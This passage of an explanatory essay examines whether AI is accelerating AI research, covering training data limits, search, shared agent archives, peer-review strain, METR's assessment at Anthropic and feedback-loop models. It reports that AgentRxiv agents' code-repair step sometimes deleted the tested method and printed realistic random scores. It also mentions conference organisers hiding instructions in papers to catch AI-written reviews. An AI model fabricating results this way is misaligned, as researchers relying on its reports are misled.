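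Token counts are a poor measure of knowledge, though. Researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post most of their papers on arXiv, an online archive, before or instead of sending them to a journal. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) reports that arXiv received 284,486 papers in 2025. At perhaps 12,000 tokens each, they contain about 3.4 billion tokens, or about a ten-thousandth of Qwen3's training data. A model trained without them would be a year behind in those fields, even though its training set would be almost the same size.

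Google estimated in 2010 that about 130 million different books existed, and by 2019 it had scanned more than 40 million. At 100,000 tokens each, the other 90 million would add 9 trillion tokens, only 3% of the stock, but some of what they contain exists nowhere else.

Publishers charge for many journal articles, and companies keep their emails, code and laboratory notebooks private. For AI research, the most useful private records may be AI companies' logs of past experiments. A company can give its AI agents its own logs, but not those of its competitors.

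Researchers also seldom publish their failures. Suppose 100 groups try a training method that doesn't work, and by chance it appears to work for five of them. If only those five publish, an AI that reads every paper will find five successes and no failures. To judge the method properly, it would need the notes of the other 95 groups, who had no reason to put them online.

### Searching while working

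How much a copy gains from searching the internet depends on how well it searches. In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, a test of questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. GPT-4o answered 0.6% of them correctly from memory and 1.9% when it could browse. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained to search persistently, answered 51.5% correctly. The test exaggerates the general value of search, because OpenAI chose questions that require it and had trained Deep Research on similar ones.

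Training on the live internet also seems to help. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compares small research agents with 7 billion parameters each. Agents trained with live web access consistently did better than those trained on stored or simulated pages. However, different teams built them, and the agents also differed in other ways.

Search can also inflate test scores. *SkyRL-Agent* (2025) warns that an agent may find a benchmark's answers online. Answers to open research questions aren't online, so an agent's score on a leaked test could greatly overstate how much search would help it discover something.

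A better test gives the same model the same budget with and without search. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of 26 long engineering tasks, includes such a test of five recent models, among them Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model attempts every task eight times with search and eight times without, for a total of 2,080 attempts. The models search a stored copy of the web from October 1, 2026, so no run benefits from pages published later.

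On five of the tasks, the researchers also told two models to look for earlier work before writing any code and to reuse whatever fitted. In matching runs without web access, the models received the same advice but had to rely on their memory and the files they had. This design separates the value of search from the value of stopping to think about what others have done, which a simple comparison of agents with and without search can't do.

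### Barriers to reading

Many website owners are trying to keep AI companies out. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, studied C4, a widely used collection of web text. It reported in 2024 that within a single year, site owners had fully restricted AI developers' use of about 5% of all tokens in C4 and 28% of those from the most important and best-maintained sources. In July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages) by default on new customers' sites and letting some owners charge for access.

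Other owners sell licences to their material. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, which owns the Journal, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Such a price matters less to a company that runs millions of copies of an AI than to a small laboratory.

US law on training AI on books is unsettled. In June 2025, the federal judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally buy printed books, scan them and train on them, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over roughly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 per book. In a similar case, also in June, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in favour of Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales. But he also wrote that training on books without permission would be illegal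 in many circumstances. If other courts agree with Alsup, developers will have a fairly cheap legal way to get text that nobody has put online.

An AI's running copies are also limited by how many requests a website can answer. *Quick Update on API Usage and Rate Limits* (Maltzan, May 2026) reported that arXiv's servers were under heavy load and that arXiv would have to delay any increase in how often programs could query them. arXiv asks each user's programs to wait three seconds between requests. At that rate, 30,000 agents sharing one connection would need 25 hours to make one request each.

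A company can avoid this queue by downloading the papers and storing them itself. It can't do the same with a service that runs a new calculation for each request, or with a database that changes every minute. Running more copies of the AI doesn't increase the number of requests these services can handle.

### Agents with their own archive

An AI company fully controls one source of knowledge, its agents' own research. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) is the closest thing to a direct experiment on the value of access to such research. The models it used are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

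Researchers built a "laboratory" of several agents, which searched the literature, planned and ran an experiment, and wrote a paper about it. All the agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini. Their goal was to find better ways of prompting a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in the MATH-500 test. Before each new project, the laboratory read five papers from arXiv and five of its own earlier papers from a shared archive.

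Without any special technique, GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems. After the laboratory had written 40 papers, its best technique raised this to 78.2%. When Schmidgall and Moor took away the archive, the best scores levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8% after about ten papers. The laboratory could still read arXiv in those runs, so the difference of 22 to 24 problems is evidence about the value of the agents' own earlier work, not the value of human literature.

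Schmidgall and Moor then ran three laboratories in parallel, all using the same archive. The three laboratories reached 76.2% after seven papers, compared with 23 for the single laboratory. If that means seven papers each, they wrote 21 in total, so they had wasted very little effort up to that point.

Later, the extra laboratories contributed much less. By the end, the three had written 120 papers for about $280, compared with $92 for the single laboratory's 40 papers. Their best technique scored 79.8%, solving only eight more problems than the single laboratory's best. That difference could easily be luck, since the three laboratories made three times as many attempts. Three more single-laboratory runs averaged 77.4%, while the three parallel laboratories averaged 78.7%.

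The single laboratory's best technique had the model try several lines of reasoning and combine the answers according to its confidence in each. The technique also raised GPT-4o mini's scores on three other tests, so the gain was not limited to MATH-500. But it closely resembled already published methods. Schmidgall and Moor found that the better techniques were mostly variations on existing ones.

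Some of the agents' papers also contained invented results. When an experiment's code failed, an automatic repair step sometimes deleted the method under test and made the program print realistic but random scores. Schmidgall and Moor checked the code and output by hand before accepting any score. Without such checks, an archive would spread these errors to every laboratory that used it.

Later projects have given stronger agents a shared record, but few have compared them with agents that lack one. The closest to such a comparison is Chen and colleagues' test at Anthropic, in which five copies made more progress with a forum than without it, although each setup ran only once. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a stricter comparison, in which agents lose access to the results of earlier trials but keep the best code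 so far. These agents still keep some of what they learned, because the code contains the earlier improvements.

*Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a website open to anyone's AI agents. The site lists mathematical problems with automatic checks, publishes the best solutions and has a forum for each problem. By May 2026, agents had set records on 11 problems, though several of the improvements were tiny.

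One of the larger improvements was to the record for how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere without overlapping. In three dimensions the maximum is 12. In 11 dimensions it is unknown, and the record was 593. An agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres that overlapped slightly. Another agent started from this arrangement, found a much better way to reduce the overlaps, and noticed that certain measurements were very close to whole numbers. Rounding them produced a valid solution, and the researchers then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres. The second agent benefited from the first agent's unfinished work, but we can't tell how long it would have taken alone.

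### How one copy's learning reaches the others

The simplest way for a copy to share what it has learned is to write it down. In *Agora*, a project at Nvidia (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 agents worked for almost 12 days without a manager. They shared a record built on Git, a program that keeps every version of a file. The agents posted 1,703 contributions, including failures and untested ideas, and the best result built on a chain of 145 contributions.

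Notes reach other copies almost at once, but at 500 tokens per contribution, reading every contribution to Agora would take about 850,000 tokens. Agents already spend much of their effort on such reading. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* examines one run in which 57.9% of the shell commands that the researchers could interpret were for files in the shared record.

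A shared record can also lead every agent to the same idea. After five days, Agora's agents had concentrated on one approach. Zhang and colleagues added a display of neglected ideas and prompted eight agents to read it first. Within a day, agents had started on a different approach. Even a well-organised record leaves out any tacit knowledge a copy has picked up.

A developer can get around the reading problem by training a model on records of other agents' work. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, on step-by-step records of GPT-5 doing machine-learning research. This raised the model's overall score on a set of research tasks by 1.8%. Adding records from the newer GPT-5.4 brought the improvement to 7.0%.

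In this case a weak model learned from stronger ones. Copies of a company's best model have no stronger model to learn from, so they would have to learn from their own successes. That requires a way to tell which attempts succeeded. A model trained on AgentRxiv's unchecked papers, for example, might have learned to invent results. Training also takes time, and the other copies benefit only after the developer switches them to the newly trained model.

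The most direct method is to combine the weights. Suppose a developer makes 100 copies of a model and trains each one on a different task. Because the copies share a design and starting weights, the developer can average the changes to each weight across the copies and add the result to the original model. This works fairly well if the copies learned similar things. If each copy learned something different, averaging reduces each change to a hundredth of its original strength. Adding the changes without averaging preserves their strength, but they can then interfere with one another.

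Developers avoid much of this problem during ordinary training by combining updates after every small step, before the copies have drifted apart. But a model with a trillion weights takes up about a terabyte even at one byte per weight, so constant merging requires very fast connections. It also requires training the copies as they work, because their weights don't change in normal use and there would be nothing to merge.

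Combining weights is much harder when models have different designs, because there is no simple way to match a weight in one with a weight in another. Agora's agents worked on this problem. They had to use 141 trained models to set the weights of a small new model whose design matched none of them, without training it or using any training text. They reduced its error score from 3.39 to 1.899, which closed 62% of the gap to a trained GPT-2 model of about the same size. The best method mostly transferred statistics about which tokens tend to follow which, so it probably left out much of the larger models' knowledge.

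### Whether checking has become the scarce step

Scientific institutions were already struggling to check all the papers they received, and AI has made papers much easier to produce. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. Monthly submissions doubled from 2016 to 2024, then doubled again in the next two years. arXiv doesn't review papers in full, but volunteer moderators reject ones that fall below its standards. The chair of its advisory council told Gault (2026), of the news site 404 Media, that a small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which delayed other people's papers by days or weeks.

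Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has limited each author to two new papers a month. It had already begun to require newcomers to get an endorsement from an established author. In May, it announced a one-year ban for authors who clearly hadn't checked what an AI wrote for them, although Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes doubts that anyone could enforce this at scale. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions rose to a record 42,152 in the first month of the cap. But October has one more day than September, so the daily rate grew by only about 1%.

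*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) points out that if each researcher writes k times as many papers and the number of reviewers stays the same, each paper gets about 1/k as much attention. Achim cites figures from a large journal submission system, where invitations to review more than doubled between 2018 and 2024 but the share accepted fell from 43% to 22%. If invitations had exactly doubled, from 100 to 200, the number of reviewers would have gone from 43 to 44. Editors were working much harder to find about the same number of reviewers, even though AI could not write a convincing paper for most of that period.

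Conferences can keep up with submissions better if they require authors to review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*). But its review committee tripled to 28,000 people, so it had about 50% more members per paper. The supply of reviewers can therefore grow, though the new ones may not have been as careful or as expert.

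Many peer reviewers do not seem to check papers closely. At NeurIPS 2025, another large AI conference, at least three people reviewed each submission. GPTZero, a company that sells a tool for finding invented citations, later found at least 100 of them in 51 of the 4,841 accepted papers it examined (about 1%), according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. A false citation doesn't make a paper's results wrong, but it is one of the easiest errors to check for.

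Some reviewers have had AI write their reviews. The organisers of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning hid instructions in papers that would make an AI insert telltale phrases into its review, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical blog post, adds that the organisers caught 800 reviews by people assigned to a no-AI policy and rejected about 500 papers by those reviewers. The organisers checked all 800 reviews by hand, which took even more human time.

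In Achim's economic model, making research easier to produce could leave science with less knowledge it can rely on. Journal editors can't see a paper's quality directly, so they use visible signs such as its scope to decide how much scrutiny it should get. This works as long as weaker researchers find ambitious work too hard to imitate. As AI makes imitation easier, editors have to demand more of authors to tell ambitious work from imitations, which also gives reviewers more to check. Reviewers then spend more of their time on weak papers, some decide that reviewing is no longer worth the effort, and the amount of verified knowledge stops growing or falls.

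Some evidence supports the first step. Achim cites a study in which sophisticated writing was associated with a better chance of publication for papers written by people, but a worse chance for papers written with AI help. Cohen reports in *AI is flooding peer review* that submissions to the management journal Organization Science rose 42% after ChatGPT appeared, and that its editors rejected papers more often when a detection program found more AI writing in them. In Achim's model, making research easier to produce would not reduce verified knowledge if editors could see quality directly, and better checking tools or submission fees would also help.

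AI could provide some of those tools. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes how an AI that followed a strict routine of criticising its own answers found a subtle flaw in an advanced cryptography proof. But Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that current tools for checking papers are unreliable. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), agents review one another's papers before adding them to a shared archive, but agents that run on the same model may miss the same errors.

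Agora's agents checked each other's work by repeating experiments, which is more convincing than giving an opinion. They posted 165 checks of 95 contributions and reported no failures. That is encouraging, but they checked only about 6% of all contributions, and repeating an experiment can confirm a score without showing that the method is useful elsewhere.

AI companies depend less on journals than most scientists do, because they can often test a new method by training a model with it. They could also have copies of their AI read everything on arXiv. At 12,000 tokens a paper, September's submissions come to fewer than 500 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the trillions that OpenAI's models were producing each day in 2025. Testing which of the papers' methods work would take more computing than reading them, and it would use the same chips as the company's own experiments.

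## What measurements inside AI companies show

AI companies know things about their own progress that outside experiments can't measure, such as how good their unreleased models are and how much computing power went into them. Until late 2026, the public mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts. Then Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access to some of its records so that METR could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

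### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of agents. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it run Claude for free.

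METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and an easily graded result. Most but not all of the METR staff on the project agreed.

The main evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number so that researchers can compare models that weren't all run on the same tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before.

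The estimate depends partly on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, called Models 2, 3 and 4 by METR, that finished training between July and October. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 in its technical report on Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

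### How firm the doubling is

News reports give different ranges for METR's estimate because the assessment contains several.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Trend in Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Trend with other developers' models included | 1.4 times |

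The 95% interval covers only the statistical error in one version of the analysis. When the analysts make other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. The range from 1.3 to 3 is a judgement based on all the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz calls it a confidence interval in his newsletter, thezvi, but METR said only that it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or to 3.

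According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make their scores a worse guide to real ability. The first explanation would remove more than half of the apparent acceleration.

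The index also favours work that is easy to check. Anthropic's models may have improved less on messier tasks, such as deciding which research problem to pursue, where people still seem to have the advantage. However, METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, which a year-long average would understate. It also notes that the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

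METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so the result is unlikely to simply reflect the team's expectations. Research tends to get harder, and progress has depended on growing computing power, so a large speed-up would require a large increase in some other input. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi.

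### How much of it AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was still using more compute to train each generation of models, but that growth had not sped up enough to explain the acceleration.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress sped up to 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

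The help came mostly from AI working as an assistant. Staff told METR that fully autonomous work contributed less, although there were signs that it would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarising METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Anthropic's AI-assisted research has become much faster, but it isn't fully automated.

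Outsiders can't check most of this. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. Much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

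Even so, the public learned more from the assessment than from Anthropic. In August, the company said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that METR read. The central estimate in that version was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

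That difference matters because Anthropic has a safety threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has published no detailed reply so far. McCandlish said on November 5 that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that the company would publish an analysis within weeks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. A company in that position has reasons to advertise fast progress and to play down the dangers, which makes METR's separate judgement more useful.

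### Twelve times the work, twice the progress

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than the test scores show. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice the figure staff had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express.

If researchers really did 12 times as much work and progress only doubled, something else must be limiting it. By Amdahl's law, for instance, speeding up 55% of the work 12-fold only about doubles the overall pace if the other 45% takes as long as before. That 45% could be waiting for experiments, checking results or deciding what to do next. A shortage of chips would have a similar effect. With ρ at −0.5, the formula for research compute gives 2.4 times the pace for 12 times the labour.

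The twelvefold figure is probably much too high. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain isn't the same as the company's. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) also found that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

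People can mean different things by "productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to an earlier claim by Anthropic, suggests a strict test. A fourfold gain would mean that the company would be just as happy to give up AI entirely in exchange for every technical employee being able to do four hours of work in each hour, including thinking and meetings. According to the article, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was that useful. By the same test, a twelvefold gain would be equivalent to each employee doing a year's work in a month.

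People also use AI for work that they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer might have an agent build a display of results in ten minutes that would have taken two hours by hand. That looks like a twelvefold gain, but the display may have justified only 15 minutes of work. Participants in a separate METR (2026) survey of AI users reported a similar gap, with a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work. METR gives reasons to doubt that even those gains were so large.

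Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Under standard economic assumptions, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have made each researcher more than twice as productive. In one common formula, for example, if coding counts for a third of research, eight times as much code makes a researcher twice as productive, because the cube root of eight is two. Kwa's calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

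Timing also explains part of the gap. Staff were describing the tools they had in October 2026, whereas the index covers a year of models, most of them built with weaker tools. If the newest model is much more useful for research, the effects will appear mainly in models that Anthropic hasn't finished training.

The gap between 12 and two is therefore a reason to suspect a bottleneck, but not proof of one. METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, and the computing power used for training and experiments, and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. A bottleneck could still be slowing progress without stopping it. METR also changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detail, so it isn't confident in this finding. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding, so outsiders can't use the assessment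 to settle the dispute over research compute.

### What the companies count

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude carries the work forward while people supervise it. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so a shared tendency to overrate AI work could affect the whole series.

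Claude's share of the work also doesn't measure its contribution to progress. Even if Claude had done its 26% without taking up any staff time, people would have had about 35% more time for each part of the remaining work, which would not be enough to double the pace of progress. This fits METR's finding that most of the benefit comes from help with work that people still lead.

thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to doing all of it by the end of that year. But the tasks that Claude took over first were presumably the easiest to hand over. The last few could take much longer, and they matter more to the outcome, since a company that still needs people for one essential step can't go faster than those people.

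Anthropic also said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. This figure is an even weaker measure of progress. A company can reach 80% by having AI write the same programs as before, or by adding a lot of routine code to a small amount that people write with care.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September, the company said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to step in during more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

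Ramez Naam reads OpenAI's figures more sceptically. He finds that its models' scores on real research tasks from inside the company have stayed roughly flat while their scores on public tests have climbed. If he is right, some of the improvement in these indexes doesn't help AI do the research needed to improve itself. He published his argument in September, before METR's assessment, and it concerns a different company.

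*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a similar gap in the experiment with two unpublished papers that Salvaggio discusses. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 handled the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got much the same outcome, so the weakness was not limited to Claude.

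This is compatible with METR's finding. The agents in the experiment had to choose their own approach and decide when to abandon it, whereas Anthropic's staff can make those decisions themselves and leave the engineering to Claude. An AI that would fail as an independent researcher can still save a good researcher a lot of time. Both companies have also released stronger models since the experiment.

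### How strong the loop would have to be

None of these figures directly shows whether progress could keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive.

An example with invented numbers shows where such a threshold comes from. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of a company's algorithms adds five points to its model's score, and that after each doubling, the same research effort raises efficiency at only half the previous percentage rate because the easier ideas have been used up. AI then has to double research productivity over those five points to keep the pace steady. A gain of 15% per point does this almost exactly, since 1.15⁵ is about 2.01.

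Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. In the example, five points at 9% would raise productivity 1.54-fold, too little to offset the halving. The pace would fall to 77% of what it was, and the next doubling would take 30% longer. They therefore find the loop too weak to sustain itself, though they also see ample evidence that the gain per point is rising.

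Cunningham and colleagues derived the 9% figure from companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, so any error in those reports carries over to it. At 9% per point, a model that scores 20 points higher would make research 5.6 times as productive. If engineers overstated the gain and research was really only 2.8 times as productive, the gain per point would be about 5%. Given the doubts about Anthropic's polls, an error of that size seems quite possible.

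Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, while Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain per point would have to be only about 1.7 times as large. Neither estimate is precise, but the difference matters because if the loop is strengthening, it could close the smaller gap within a few generations of models.

### Whether METR's result changes the estimate

A doubling of the pace doesn't show that the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, because a weaker loop can also make progress much faster while other inputs keep growing.

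At 9% per point against the required 15%, AI offsets about 60% of the rising difficulty. If growth in staff and chips alone would bring one unit of software progress a year, that unit makes another 0.6 units possible, those bring a further 0.36, and so on. The total approaches 2.5 units a year and stays there. If the company stopped adding staff and chips, progress would gradually slow.

| Share of the rising difficulty that AI offsets | Eventual pace, compared with no help from AI |
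|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 25% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 100% or more | Keeps rising |

METR's figure can be roughly converted into these terms. Suppose that software and training compute each used to supply half of Anthropic's progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume for AI in general, and that training compute kept growing as before. For overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast, software progress must have become 2.8 times as fast. If AI caused all of that acceleration, it offset about 64% of the rising difficulty, and if it caused 80%, it offset about 51%.

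Both figures are close to the 60% implied by Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, although METR used test scores and they used reports of engineers' productivity. METR's result therefore supports their view that the loop is substantial but not yet self-sustaining. Even if overall progress had become three times as fast, the same calculation would give only 80%.

A serious weakness of the conversion is that it assumes the pace has had time to settle. When the loop gets stronger, the pace takes a while to catch up, and Anthropic's acceleration is only about a year old. AI could therefore be offsetting more of the difficulty than the present pace suggests, perhaps all of it.

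Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this point with a model similar to Cunningham and colleagues'. He defines a reproduction number, like the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here, a is how much an improvement in AI could raise the productivity of research, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model after testing and other delays, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes. When R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation. A company can progress quickly with R below 1 if it spends heavily on people and chips, and R can be above 1 for some time before anyone notices.

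Suppose R is 1.2 and each generation of models takes four months. A small extra improvement then grows by at most 20% per generation, however much research the company does, so it takes at least 15 months to double. In the first year, this growth would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary period of successful research.

The loop could also strengthen without a cleverer model if χ, the fraction of the productivity gain that gets through, increased. If AI could add 24% to research productivity per point but only half of that got through, the gain would be 12%, below the 15% threshold. Faster checking that let 70% through would raise it to about 17%. In their polls, Anthropic's staff may be describing something like a, the gain before χ is applied, while the test scores reflect what remains afterward.

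A single company may also be the wrong unit to measure. In Burtsev's model, several companies can form a self-sustaining loop together even if none could alone. Suppose each of two companies gets an R of 0.7 from its own improvements and another 0.4 from what it learns from the other. Each would slow down alone, but together their R is 1.1. Companies learn from one another through published papers, new products and staff who change jobs, but METR measured only what happened inside one company. This partly supports McCandlish's reason for the redactions, since a detailed account of what sped up Anthropic's research could speed up research elsewhere.
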